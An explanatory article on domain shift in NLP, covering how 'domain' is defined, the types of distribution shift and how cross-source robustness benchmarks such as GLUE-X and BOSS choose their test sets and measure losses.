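# Domain shift in NLP: evaluating robustness by training on one dataset source and testing on others

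## What a domain is in text, and how the cross-source test works

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds computer programs to handle human language, such as programs that sort reviews into positive and negative, work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, or answer questions about a passage. Most of these programs are models that learn a task from a dataset of examples, each paired with the right answer (its label). To check a model, researchers usually train it on some of the examples and measure how often it gets the rest right. These test examples come from the same distribution as the training data, so researchers call them in-distribution (ID).

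A model may be used on text quite different from its training data. For example, a classifier that learned sentiment from film reviews may be used to sort complaints about airlines. Researchers therefore run a cross-source test, in which they train a model on one dataset (the source) and score it on other datasets for the same task (the targets). Data from a distribution other than the training one are called out-of-distribution (OOD). When the score falls on a target, the usual explanation is domain shift, meaning that the target belongs to a different domain from the source, but how much this explains depends on how "domain" is defined.

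### What "domain" refers to

*Can Humans Identify Domains?* (Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2024) traces the modern term "domain" back to the work of linguists on "sublanguages" in the early 1980s. The term now covers several properties of text. Topic is what a text is about. Genre is its communicative purpose and the conventions that go with it, as in an interview, a textbook or a novel. Register is the kind of language a situation calls for, such as formal or chatty, and it can change within a text, whereas genre applies to the whole text. Medium is the channel, such as speech, print or Twitter. These properties can be combined freely, so newspapers, novels and tweets can all be about football.

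In practice, researchers usually define a domain by the source of the text. Ramponi and Plank (2020), in *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP*, observe that a domain is typically some coherent type of corpus, determined by the dataset at hand. Their example is the Penn Treebank, a collection of Wall Street Journal text with hand-made grammatical analyses. NLP researchers have almost universally treated it as the standard example of news, although it also contains reviews and some prose.

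A text's source is an unreliable guide to its domain. In *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, Plank (2016) trained part-of-speech taggers, programs that mark each word as a noun, a verb and so on, on Wall Street Journal text and tested them on other material. The best tagger scored 97.85% on unseen Journal text, about 92% on emails and on web answers, and 92.26% on one Twitter sample, but only 67.16% on another. In the second Twitter sample, 52% of the words never occurred in the training text, compared with 28% in the first. So Twitter is not really one domain, at least for tagging. Unfamiliar vocabulary is not an adequate definition of a domain either. Once Plank excluded the second Twitter sample and some foreign-language tests, the share of unknown words no longer correlated significantly with accuracy, though only six test sets remained.

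Neither survey finds any common ground on a definition. Among the attempts Plank collects, one attributes the differences between domains mostly to vocabulary, and another defines a domain as "the style, genre, and medium of a document". Each covers some of the ways texts vary but omits others, such as the author's age or the share of sentences that are commands (about a hundred times as high in one web corpus as in newswire). Plank proposes replacing sharp categories with a "variety space" that has many dimensions. A dataset is a sample from P(X, Y | V), where X is the texts, Y their labels and V all the hidden factors that shaped them. A domain is then a region of this space, with some members more typical than others. This is probably the right picture, but it is hard to use because nobody knows how many factors V contains or what they all are, so nobody can measure how far apart two datasets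 lie.

Human readers cannot reliably identify a text's domain from the text alone. Barrett and colleagues hired 12 annotators to label about 9,100 English sentences from 11 genres, with three annotators per sentence. The majority choice matched the recorded genre for 68% of single sentences and 81% of five-sentence passages. Agreement among the annotators (Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.53 for sentences and 0.66 for passages. All three annotators labeled "Is that all that's left?" as conversation, but it comes from a work of fiction. When annotators chose a topic from a hundred library catalogue headings, agreement was lower, at 0.42 for sentences and 0.38 for passages. It was higher for sentences because annotators easily agreed that many short ones had no topic. Matching 68% of sentences across 11 genres is far better than guessing, so genre is a real property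 of text, but its boundaries are unclear, especially between academic writing, biography and textbooks.

Barrett and colleagues also say that "domain" typically refers to any property, apart from differences between languages, that makes models transfer worse. As a definition this would be circular, because the drop in score would be explained by a change of domain whose only evidence was the drop itself.

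### The formal definition and the kinds of shift

A mathematical definition escapes the circle by keeping quiet about what makes a domain hang together. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, describe a domain as a joint distribution P(X, Y) over inputs and labels, that is, as a statement of how probable each pairing of a text with a label is. A domain shift occurs when the joint distribution of the source differs from that of the target. The rules of probability allow two ways of splitting it:

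P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

Here P(X) is how often each text occurs, P(Y | X) is the rule that links a text to its label, and P(Y) is the proportion of each label. Each of these can change, and sentiment classification has examples of all three.

In covariate shift, the texts change but the rule for labeling them stays the same. Blitzer, Foster and Kakade (2011) give the example of a sentiment classifier trained on book reviews and applied to reviews of kitchen appliances. A positive book review might say "packed with fascinating info", while a kitchen review might praise a pan as "a breeze to clean up" or complain that something is "leaking on my countertop". A person would label each phrase the same way in either domain, but a classifier that has only seen book reviews has had little or no chance to learn that leaking is bad.

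Label shift is a change in the proportions of the labels. Suppose the makers of the source dataset balanced it to have equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, while the target contains reviews as they arrive, four in five of them positive. Even if people phrase praise and complaints the same way in both, a classifier trained on the source will tend to label too many borderline target reviews negative.

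In concept shift, the same text would receive different labels in the two datasets. "Much smaller than I expected" is praise for a hearing aid and a complaint about a hotel room. No classifier given only the words of the reviews can label both correctly.

Ramponi and Plank define a domain as only the space of texts together with P(X), and treat the labelling rule as part of the task. The hotel room example is then a change of task, not of domain. Their convention is sensible for designing a method that has no target labels. The joint definition fits a cross-source test better, because a researcher comparing two existing datasets gets all their differences at once and cannot isolate covariate shift. The drawback is that "domain shift" then means only that something differs. Researchers also cannot compute the parts of the joint distribution directly from the data. A review of any length normally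 occurs only once, so P(X) for whole texts has to be estimated with a model.

In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) instead divide the features of a text into background features, which are statistically independent of the label, and semantic features, which are not. Background shift is a change in background features, such as style or genre. Between film reviews on IMDB and book reviews on GoodReads, for example, "movie" changes to "book", but "best" and "beautifully" still signal approval. Semantic shift is a change in semantic features. Their main case is the appearance of classes that were absent from training, as when a flight-booking system gets a request for meal vouchers.

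They then compared two ways of spotting OOD text. One uses a classifier's confidence, and the other uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation, perplexity scored 97.9 at telling short film-review extracts (the SST-2 dataset) from full IMDB reviews, while confidence scored 66.2. For news stories from unseen categories, confidence did better, scoring 78.9 against 60.2 for perplexity. Text can differ clearly from the training data without reducing accuracy much. Although the two kinds of review are almost perfectly distinguishable, the classifier trained on the extracts lost only 1.8 points of accuracy on the full reviews, falling from 93.8% to 92.0%.

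Cross-source tests mainly involve background shift, because a model with five possible outputs cannot get a sixth class right, so researchers merge or drop classes until the label sets match. For natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, Arora and colleagues had some datasets with three labels (entailment, neutral, contradiction) and one with two, so they merged neutral and contradiction into "non-entailment". Background and semantic shift are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. The word "leaking" carries sentiment, which makes it a semantic feature, but it can be new to the classifier without any new class appearing. Arora and colleagues accept that the two shifts often occur together, and they sort pairs of datasets by whichever seems more prominent.

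### The procedure and its matrix

*Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification* (Faraji, Molavi and colleagues, 2026) provides a small, complete example of the test. The task is to assign exam questions to the levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to rate how demanding a question is, from remembering a fact to creating something new.

1. Pick a task for which several labelled datasets exist. Faraji and colleagues found five, which go by the names of their first authors: Yahya (600 questions), Sangodiah (415), Mohammed (126), Gani (1,200) and Scaria (1,838). A language model wrote the questions in the last one, and people wrote the rest.
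2. Map the label sets onto each other. Some of the datasets used Bloom's original levels and others a later revision, so the researchers converted everything to the revised levels. Shared names do not guarantee that two teams label by the same rule.
3. Pick one dataset as the source and split it, in this case at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing.
4. Train on the larger part. Any tuning of the model's settings should use source data only, since a setting chosen for its score on a target lets information about the target into the model. Faraji and colleagues took the settings for their neural model from earlier work.
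5. Score the model on the held-back part of the source and then, with no further training, on each of the other datasets.
6. Report the difference. Then start again with the next dataset as the source.

The square table below, ordered from the largest dataset to the smallest, shows the results for BERT, a 2018 language model that Faraji and colleagues trained further on the labelled questions. The scores are weighted F1. For each level, F1 combines the share of the model's assignments that were right with the share of true cases it found. The weighted score averages these F1 values according to how often each level occurs. A perfect score is 1.

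| Trained on | Scaria | Gani | Yahya | Sangodiah | Mohammed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaria | **0.84** | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Gani | 0.52 | **0.91** | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Yahya | 0.68 | 0.61 | **0.84** | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Sangodiah | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.47 | **0.80** | 0.48 |
| Mohammed | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.37 | **0.76** |

Each row belongs to one trained model and each column to one test set. The bold cells on the diagonal are in-distribution scores, where the training and test questions come from the same dataset. Earlier work on this task usually reported only these. Every other cell is a cross-source score. The model trained on Yahya, in the middle row, scores 0.84 on held-back Yahya questions and between 0.58 and 0.69 on the other datasets, so it loses 0.26 on Sangodiah and 0.15 on Mohammed. The average loss over all 20 off-diagonal cells is 0.28. Reading down a column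 keeps the test set fixed and changes the training data. Models trained on other datasets score from 0.31 to 0.76 on Gani, against 0.91 for the model trained on Gani. Calderon and colleagues call the loss along a row the source drop and the shortfall within a column the target drop.

Some cells are less reliable than others because the Mohammed dataset has only 126 questions, about 100 for training and 25 for the in-distribution test. Each question in that test changes accuracy by four percentage points. The poor scores across the Mohammed row may be due as much to the small training set as to anything unusual about its questions.

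The transfer from Sangodiah to Gani is the exception, with a loss of only 0.04, while the reverse direction loses 0.23. Faraji and colleagues infer that the Sangodiah questions already cover the variety found in Gani. Another possible explanation is that the two datasets are not fully independent. Sangodiah also co-authored the paper behind the Gani dataset, so the two may share labelling habits or even questions, and Faraji and colleagues report no check for overlap.

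They ran the same test on a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, using weighted word counts that give verbs extra importance. Its average loss was slightly smaller than BERT's, at 0.25, because its diagonal scores were lower. It still did worse than BERT on other sources, with an average off-diagonal score of about 0.51 against 0.55.

Faraji and colleagues read the losses as a sign that Bloom labels depend on the teacher and the course, which would make this partly a case of concept shift. That is plausible, but we can't tell it apart from a change in the questions using the matrix alone. They also gave the questions to GPT-5, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, without training it on any of the five datasets. With no examples in the prompt, it scored between 0.71 and 0.76 on every dataset, better than all but one of BERT's off-diagonal cells. Its best scores, up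 to 0.84, came from prompts containing examples and typical verbs from the dataset under test, so they are not cross-source scores.

### Where the test came from

The matrix is older than neural networks in NLP. *The Domain Dependence of Parsing* (Sekine, 1997) studied parsers, programs that recover the grammatical structure of sentences, using the Brown corpus, a collection of American English sorted into categories such as press reportage and romance. Sekine built grammars from different parts of the corpus, using about the same amount of text for each, and tested them on eight categories. On press reportage, a grammar learned from press reportage found 66.6% of the correct phrases, and one learned from fiction found 62.2%. In general, grammars learned from the same category as the test text did best, followed by those learned from related categories, a mixture of all categories, and unrelated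 categories.

*Corpus Variation and Parser Performance* (Gildea, 2001) compared two separate corpora, the Wall Street Journal and Brown. The figures here come from *Reranking and Self-Training for Parser Adaptation* (McClosky, Charniak and Johnson, 2006). A parser trained on the Journal scored 86.4 on the Journal and 80.6 on Brown. A parser trained on Brown scored higher on Brown, at 84.0, even though the annotated part of the Brown corpus is smaller (about 25,000 sentences against 40,000). Adding the Journal data to the Brown training data raised that score only to 84.3. Both corpora had the same style of grammatical annotation, so the labelling rule was about as constant as it ever is in a test of this kind.

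*Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders* (Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira, 2007) introduced a set of Amazon reviews that became the starting point for much later work on sentiment. The set covers books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews for each, which gives 12 ordered pairs of source and target. To reduce the accuracy lost when a classifier moves to a new domain, the paper's method finds words that behave alike in both domains, such as "terrible", and uses unlabelled reviews to learn which other words tend to appear with them. It can then treat "well-written" for a book and "reliable" for a gadget as similar. On average, the method removed 46% of the extra error caused by changing domain, compared with a classifier that made no adjustment. The paper also gives a measure of similarity between domains that correlated well with how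 successfully a classifier could adapt from one to the other.

This is domain adaptation, which differs from the cross-source test in what the researcher may see beforehand. In adaptation, the researcher knows the target and has text from it, even if that text has no labels. Plank calls this assumption unrealistic, since people who deploy a system often don't know what text it will receive. Ramponi and Plank describe harder settings. In a 2012 competition, entrants had to build one parser for reviews, weblogs, answers, emails and newsgroups, all of which they knew about in advance. An unknown target is harder still, and a cross-source test imitates that situation by withholding the target datasets until the model is finished. Even then, the target must have something in common with the source. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*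 that no model can generalise to test data that bear no resemblance to its training data.

It is hard to avoid using the target data during development. McClosky and colleagues raised a Journal-trained parser's score on Brown from 82.9 to 87.8 without training on any Brown sentences, almost matching the 88.4 of a system trained on Brown. The gain came from using a second program to re-rank the parser's candidate analyses and from adding 2.5 million newspaper sentences that the system had parsed itself. But they chose how much extra news to use based on scores on a development portion of Brown. For a strict test on an unseen target, they would have had to choose using Journal text, where a different mixture scored best, although the two resulting parsers differed little on Brown.

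## How the training and test sources are chosen

A cross-source test needs at least two sets of texts labelled for the same task. Labelling new text is expensive, so researchers nearly always use datasets that other people made for other purposes. They can create a domain shift by splitting one dataset by its metadata, for instance training on reviews of clothes and testing on reviews of music, or by pairing two datasets that share a task but come from different places.

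When a single dataset is split by source, the parts have the same collectors, the same label definitions and usually the same annotators, so the labelling rule should stay the same while the texts differ. When two separate datasets are paired, all of these can differ at once. Pairing is closer to applying a trained model to new text in practice, but the results of a split are easier to interpret.

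### Splitting and pairing in practice

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used both methods, and several of its choices recur in later benchmarks. It tested whether pretrained Transformers cope better with new distributions than older models do. A Transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all current language models, and a pretrained one has learned from a large amount of unlabelled text before being trained on a task. BERT is an early example, and RoBERTa is a version of BERT with more pretraining data.

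They used seven datasets. They paired the two film-review datasets, SST-2 (extracts from professional reviews) and IMDb (full reviews by ordinary viewers). They split the other five:

- Yelp restaurant reviews, by cuisine (American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese).
- Amazon product reviews, by category (five kinds of clothing, plus music and films).
- MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, by genre.
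- STS-B, where the task is to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning, by the origin of the sentences (two news sources and two sets of captions).
- ReCoRD, a reading comprehension dataset, by news outlet (CNN and the Daily Mail).

For MNLI, Hendrycks and colleagues trained BERT only on transcribed telephone conversations. It scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. These differences are smaller than one might expect, since letters differ from phone calls in both medium and register. Part of the reason is probably that only the first sentence of each MNLI pair comes from the genre being tested. Crowdworkers wrote the second, following the same instructions for every genre. If they left annotation artifacts, meaning patterns that reveal the label without solving the task, a model can use the same artifacts on letters as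 on phone calls. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that benchmarks like theirs can expose a model's reliance on artifacts, because out-of-distribution examples are unlikely to contain the same ones. That is reasonable when the training and test data come from separate datasets, but not when they are parts of the same one.

Other shifts lowered scores much more, at least for older models. The table below gives some of the results for RoBERTa and for an LSTM and a ConvNet, two kinds of neural network that were common in NLP before Transformers. Both older models used word2vec, a ready-made set of word vectors. Each cell shows the score on the source, then the score on the target. The scores are accuracies, except for STS-B, where they are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100.

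| Source and target | LSTM | ConvNet | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb to SST-2 | 89.9 to 63.7 | 91.0 to 83.0 | 94.3 to 91.0 |
| SST-2 to IMDb | 87.5 to 78.0 | 85.3 to 81.0 | 95.6 to 92.8 |
| STS-B, image captions to video captions | 75.7 to 38.3 | 81.8 to 62.0 | 94.2 to 94.3 |
| STS-B, headlines to other news sentences | 66.2 to −1.9 | 67.4 to 9.8 | 91.3 to 75.5 |
| Yelp, American to Chinese | 88.0 to 87.2 | 89.6 to 88.6 | 93.0 to 90.8 |

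The first row is a good reason to run cross-source tests. The three models score within five points of each other on IMDb, but the LSTM and RoBERTa are 27 points apart on SST-2, a gap that in-distribution scores alone would not show.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that pretrained Transformers are considerably more robust than earlier models. Larger versions of BERT were no more robust than smaller ones, but RoBERTa was more robust than BERT, which they attribute to its larger and more diverse pretraining data. They don't think the amount of data fully explains robustness, because models using GloVe word vectors were much less robust than BERT, even though GloVe was trained on about 840 billion words and word fragments and BERT on about 3 billion.

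The main conclusion is well supported, but not by all seven datasets. Most of the evidence comes from the film reviews and STS-B, with some from ReCoRD. The detailed results for MNLI cover only pretrained models, and those for Amazon cover only BERT, so neither allows a comparison with older models. Yelp allows that comparison, but RoBERTa was no more robust than the ConvNet there, as both lost an average of 0.9 points over the 12 ordered pairs of cuisines. Moving from reviews of American restaurants to reviews of Chinese ones is too small a change to separate the two models.

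On ReCoRD, BERT's score fell from 53.2 to 46.7 when it was trained on CNN and tested on the Daily Mail, but rose from 48.2 to 51.8 in the other direction. Hendrycks and colleagues take this as a sign that the Daily Mail questions are harder. The choice of source dataset can therefore determine whether the result looks like a loss or a gain.

### Two larger benchmarks

WILDS, published in 2021, covers images and other data as well as text, and mainly splits them by metadata. In its Amazon task, for example, a model trains on reviews by some customers and is tested on reviews by others. To build WILDS, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues looked for shifts that happen in real use and kept only those that lowered performance substantially.

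In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) kept the training data and metrics of GLUE, a well-known collection of language understanding tasks. For each task, they looked for popular datasets from other domains with the same type of label, and ended up with 13 test sets. For SST-2, they chose IMDb, Yelp and Amazon. For the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, they found nothing suitable and made a new test set.

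Yang and colleagues report significant losses on the new targets for every model they tried. RoBERTa-large, for example, averaged 86.6 on GLUE and 65.1 on the new targets. Results varied widely by training set. Models trained on SST-2 did well on the other reviews, where RoBERTa-large scored 95.0. Those trained on MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled as paraphrases or not, did badly, with RoBERTa-large scoring 53.4.

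GLUE-X tests models trained on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, on RTE, a natural language inference dataset, among other datasets. MRPC and RTE are matched because both have two labels, but their tasks differ. "A dog is asleep on the sofa" implies "a dog is asleep" but is not a paraphrase of it. A model that learned to recognise paraphrases and answers "no" here is following its training, but GLUE-X counts the answer as an error.

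### The objection to popular datasets

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* that earlier studies, including GLUE-X and the work of Hendrycks and colleagues, used datasets picked at random or for their popularity. As a result, some targets are so similar to the source that they are hardly out-of-distribution, and others are too easy to reveal any weakness.

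Their survey of earlier work supports the criticism that datasets are chosen for their popularity. Of the nine sentiment analysis studies it includes, eight use SST and eight use IMDb or an altered version of it. All twelve studies of natural language inference use MNLI, and all seven studies of question answering use SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Much of what researchers believe about robustness in these tasks therefore depends on the peculiarities of these few datasets.

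A larger audit supports the claim that many targets are too easy. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) recorded the training and test datasets used in each of 177 papers published at the main NLP conferences between 2020 and 2022. They kept the 13 training datasets that appeared in at least four papers with an OOD or challenge-set evaluation, which left 101 combinations of training and test data. They then trained and tested 19 models, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, on these combinations.

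For 14 of the combinations, at least one model scored above 90% on its source and lost no more than three points on the target. Gupta and colleagues argue that further work on these is unlikely to teach us much about robustness. Most of the 14 didn't require a large model. A RoBERTa model trained on IMDb scored 92.4% there and 94.9% on Amazon reviews. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, went from 90.8% on SST-2 to 90.2% on the Rotten Tomatoes dataset. The second result is unsurprising because the sentences in SST-2 also come from reviews on the Rotten Tomatoes website, so the target isn't really out of distribution.

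Some familiar combinations of source and target datasets are still hard for models, including almost all of those for paraphrase identification and for checking claims against evidence. In reading comprehension, no model scored above 90 on its source while also keeping its score on a target. Among models that scored at least 85 on their source, the best result on NewsQA, a set of questions about CNN articles, was 66.6, about 25 points below that model's source score. This gap appeared even though NewsQA was not designed to trick these models.

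The audit also found a practical problem with GLUE-X, which leaves out DNLI, a dialogue-based dataset on which models trained on MNLI do badly. GLUE-X does include SNLI, which is similar to MNLI but based on image captions, and the "mismatched" part of MNLI, which contains other genres, but these models now do well on both.

### How BOSS selects its datasets

Yuan and colleagues propose their own procedure for selecting datasets and use it to build a benchmark called BOSS. The benchmark covers five tasks: sentiment analysis, toxicity detection, natural language inference, named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text) and question answering. Each task has one source dataset for training and three target datasets for testing. The figures here and below come from the June 2023 preprint.

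1. Collect the candidates. Yuan and colleagues searched Papers with Code, Kaggle and the ACL Anthology, three large online collections of datasets and papers. They dropped everything released before 2010, on the grounds that pretrained models had largely solved it, and had seven datasets left. They converted the labels to positive, neutral and negative where they could.
2. Choose a source that is large and diverse, so that a model has a fair chance to learn the task itself. Two candidates had no neutral class and two others had fewer than 10,000 examples per class. Of the rest, Yuan and colleagues preferred Amazon to Yelp because its reviews cover 29 kinds of product.
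3. Allow at most one dataset from each text source. SST and IMDb both consist of film reviews, so only one of them can be a target.
4. Prefer targets whose meaning is far from that of the source.
5. Train a model on the source, test it on every candidate, and prefer the targets on which it loses most. The model here was T5-large, a language model from Google with about 740 million parameters.

Step 4 needs a measure of distance. Yuan and colleagues used SimCSE, a model that turns a text into a vector in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. They computed a vector f(x) for each text x in a dataset D and took the average, called the centroid:

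c(D) = (1/n) · Σ f(x)

where n is the number of texts. The similarity of two datasets A and B is the cosine of the angle between their centroids, multiplied by 100:

similarity(A, B) = 100 · c(A) · c(B) / (‖c(A)‖ ‖c(B)‖)

The similarity score is 100 when two datasets' centroids point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. SST and IMDb score 84.62, the third highest among the 21 pairs of sentiment datasets. Yuan and colleagues take this as confirmation that there is barely any shift between these two datasets, the pair earlier researchers favoured.

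The table lists the candidates by their similarity to Amazon. Lengths are the average number of words per test example, and the last column gives the accuracy of the T5-large model trained on Amazon.

| Dataset | Text | Length | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (source) | Product reviews | 55 | 100 | 90.94 |
| DSC | Product reviews, also from Amazon | 130 | 86.02 | 95.63 |
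| DynaSent | Sentences selected or written to be difficult | 14 | 57.30 | 47.38 |
| Yelp | Reviews from the Yelp website | 132 | 49.22 | 89.25 |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 229 | 36.67 | 92.69 |
| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 19 | 33.70 | 75.16 |
| SemEval | Tweets | 20 | 24.74 | 49.90 |

Yuan and colleagues chose DynaSent, SemEval and SST. They preferred SST to IMDb because it is slightly less similar to Amazon and the model's performance drops more on it.

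The similarity measure has two weaknesses. It seems to capture mostly what texts are about, so it puts SST close to IMDb because both are about films, although the two are far apart by other standards. Arora and colleagues could tell the two kinds of review apart almost perfectly, and the LSTM that Hendrycks and colleagues trained on IMDb lost 26 points on SST-2. Averaging also discards the spread of a dataset, so a narrow collection and a varied one can have the same centroid.

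Similarity doesn't predict the loss very well either. DynaSent is closer to Amazon than Yelp or IMDb is, yet the model's accuracy on it is more than 40 points lower. IMDb is fairly distant, but the model scores higher there than on Amazon, partly because IMDb has no neutral reviews. Length fits the results better. The average text has at most 20 words in the three chosen targets and at least 130 in the three rejected ones. A long review usually states its author's opinion several times, whereas a single sentence may state it once, unclearly or not at all. Some of the loss may therefore come from the texts being shorter, which would make them harder for any model. This is only a suspicion, because there are just six candidates and those that differ in length also differ in labelling and style.

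### Selecting targets for their difficulty

Step 5 of the procedure makes sense if a benchmark is meant to compare methods. If every method scores 92% on a target, the target can't be used to tell which is best, and Yuan and colleagues want BOSS to stay useful as models improve. But people also use such benchmarks to judge how fragile models are in general, and the step is a serious problem for that use. A researcher who tests a model on seven datasets, keeps the three with the worst results and then reports that models do badly on new data has assumed part of the conclusion. Defining a domain as whatever makes models transfer worse is circular in much the same way.

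Yuan and colleagues also published the results for the rejected candidates, so readers can see how much the selection matters. The table compares the average loss over all candidate targets with the average over the three that went into BOSS. The measure is accuracy for the first three tasks and F1 for the other two.

| Task | Source | Score on source | Average loss, all candidates | Average loss, chosen targets |
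|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | Amazon | 90.9 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| Toxicity detection | Civil Comments | 87.2 | 14.9 | 23.8 |
| Natural language inference | MNLI | 89.4 | 26.5 | 43.9 |
| Named entity recognition | Few-NERD | 79.9 | 22.6 | 25.7 |
| Question answering | SQuAD | 93.1 | 28.4 | 42.3 |

For sentiment analysis, selecting the test sources doubles the loss. Some of the increase is legitimate, because a few of the rejected candidates, such as DSC, which consists of Amazon reviews, were too close to the source to count as targets. But even without DSC, the average loss over the remaining candidates is only 20.1 points. The effect of selection is smallest for named entity recognition, which had only four candidates. The averages over all candidates do not measure the true effect of changing source either, since the pool contains whatever datasets people happened to make and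 upload, but they at least do not depend on which results looked worst.

When the rules about similarity and difficulty conflicted, Yuan and colleagues usually gave priority to difficulty. BioNLI, a set of inference problems from biomedical abstracts, has a similarity of 2.28 to MNLI, the lowest of the inference candidates, but they rejected it because it was one of the easier ones, with an accuracy of 77.6%. It has only two classes, which probably helped the model. They set no fixed limit on similarity. They used CoNLL, a set of Reuters news stories, as a target for named entity recognition with a similarity of 73.76 to its source, but considered Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, too similar to SQuAD at 73.50.

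Yuan and colleagues explicitly exempted three targets from the similarity rule: AdvCivil for toxicity detection (95.17), AdversarialQA for question answering (96.29) and WANLI for natural language inference (85.23). They attribute the high similarity to how these datasets were made, which is correct but also means that the datasets are not examples of a new domain. Yuan and colleagues made AdvCivil themselves by inserting typos and distracting sentences into comments from the source dataset, then had three people remove examples that had become incoherent or changed their label. For AdversarialQA, people wrote questions intended to defeat existing models, about the same passages as in SQuAD. The language model GPT-3 generated the examples in WANLI to follow patterns that are difficult in MNLI.

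Question answering best shows how excluding easy test sets affects a test of domain shift. SQuAD Shifts, one of the candidates, follows the original procedure for making SQuAD but takes passages from the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon reviews as well as Wikipedia. It comes about as close as question answering gets to changing only the text, and it had the lowest similarity to SQuAD of all the candidates, with a score of 42.83. The model trained on SQuAD scored 89.0 on it, a loss of about four points. On AdversarialQA, where the passages stay the same but the questions are adversarial, the model scored 51.2, a loss of 42 points. BOSS includes AdversarialQA and leaves out SQuAD Shifts because the shift is too easy. A reader who saw only the finished benchmark would conclude that question-answering models are very sensitive to a change of domain, even though the candidate that best isolates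 such a change gave nearly the opposite result.

Four of the five tasks in BOSS have an adversarial target of this sort. Yuan and colleagues included them because they wanted one for every task that involves understanding a text and saw the shortage of such targets in earlier work as a gap. It is useful to know how a toxicity filter copes with people who are trying to get past it, but this is a separate question from how it copes with comments on another website. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) treats adversarial robustness, generalisation to new domains and dataset biases as three separate lines of research. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left adversarial examples out of their benchmark because these often have little to do with performance in real use.

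Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern. In their audit, every combination with an OOD accuracy below 44% had a challenge set as the target. They warn that such sets may not reflect ordinary changes of domain, such as a change of genre, and they ask researchers to say which type of shift they mean to test. The literature is inconsistent about this. Some of the papers they collected treat HANS, a set of sentence pairs written to expose models that rely on word overlap, as a challenge set, while others treat it as a new domain. Some papers also count NewsQA and Natural Questions as challenge sets, although both are ordinary collections.

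Another drawback of selecting targets by difficulty is that the choice depends on the model used to select them. DynaSent is in BOSS because a fine-tuned T5 failed on it, but chat models that Yuan and colleagues only prompted did far better on it. Gupta and colleagues' advice to concentrate on the combinations that models still fail on has a milder form of the same problem. The advice is good for improving models, but if researchers retire each target once a model succeeds on it, the remaining ones will always make models look fragile, however much they improve.

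Researchers would do better to choose sources using only properties they can check before running any model, such as where the text comes from, how long it is, who labelled it and with what instructions. They would keep easy test sets in the results and report challenge sets in a separate column. The resulting benchmark would not be difficult, and for some tasks researchers might find that changing the source no longer makes much difference.

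### Choices in recent papers

Most newer papers have not adopted a stricter procedure. For example, *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (December 2024) uses two benchmarks and states as an assumption that both are OOD for the models in the study. One benchmark consists of reviews from a commercial domain that is "likely underrepresented in training data". The paper uses the first 300 of about 1,200 reviews of suitable length, citing limited computing resources.

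BOSS has become a standard reference, and later work has adopted its mixture of shifts along with it. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of evaluation methods, describes BOSS as a notable attempt at a more challenging test of OOD performance. It also lists DynaSent separately as an OOD benchmark, while noting that it was produced with adversarial methods.

Popularity is also still a reason to choose a dataset. In *ICARE*, Duong, Tran and Tran (2026) tested their method for classifying text across domains on four datasets that they describe as commonly used in such research. Of the six earlier methods in their comparison table, five had used Amazon reviews. Their four datasets are Yelp, AG News (news stories), DBPedia (encyclopedia entries) and Yahoo (questions from the public). These differ in their text and in what a model has to predict, such as an opinion for Yelp and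 a story's topic for AG News. Duong and colleagues intend this, because they want a method that can learn a new task without forgetting an old one. But they call the datasets "domains", so the word now covers both a change of cuisine and a change of task.

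## Measuring the loss when the source changes

Yuan and colleagues, like most researchers who run cross-source tests, measured each loss by subtracting a model's score on the target from its score on the source. This compares one model on two test sets, and the target set may be harder. If so, even a model trained on the target would score lower there, and the subtraction can't separate that difficulty from the loss caused by training on a different source.

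### The source drop and the target drop

Calderon and colleagues separate the two by adding a third score. In their notation, the first letter stands for the training data and the second for the test data:

- SS is the score on the source of a model trained on the source.
- ST is the score of that same model on the target.
- TT is the score on the target of a model trained on the target.

They then take three differences:

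SD = SS − ST (the source drop)

TD = TT − ST (the target drop)

IDD = SS − TT (the in-domain difference)

In a square table like the one for exam questions, the source drop compares two cells in a row and the target drop two cells in a column. The in-domain difference compares two cells on the diagonal, so it involves no transfer at all, and when it is positive the target is probably the harder of the two. Adding and subtracting TT connects all three:

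SD = SS − ST = (SS − TT) + (TT − ST) = IDD + TD

For parsers trained on the Wall Street Journal and the Brown corpus, with the Journal as the source, SS is 86.4, ST is 80.6 and TT is 84.0. The source drop of 5.8 points is the sum of an in-domain difference of 2.4 and a target drop of 3.4. This split is approximate because the Brown parser had less training data, which lowers TT and makes the target drop look smaller.

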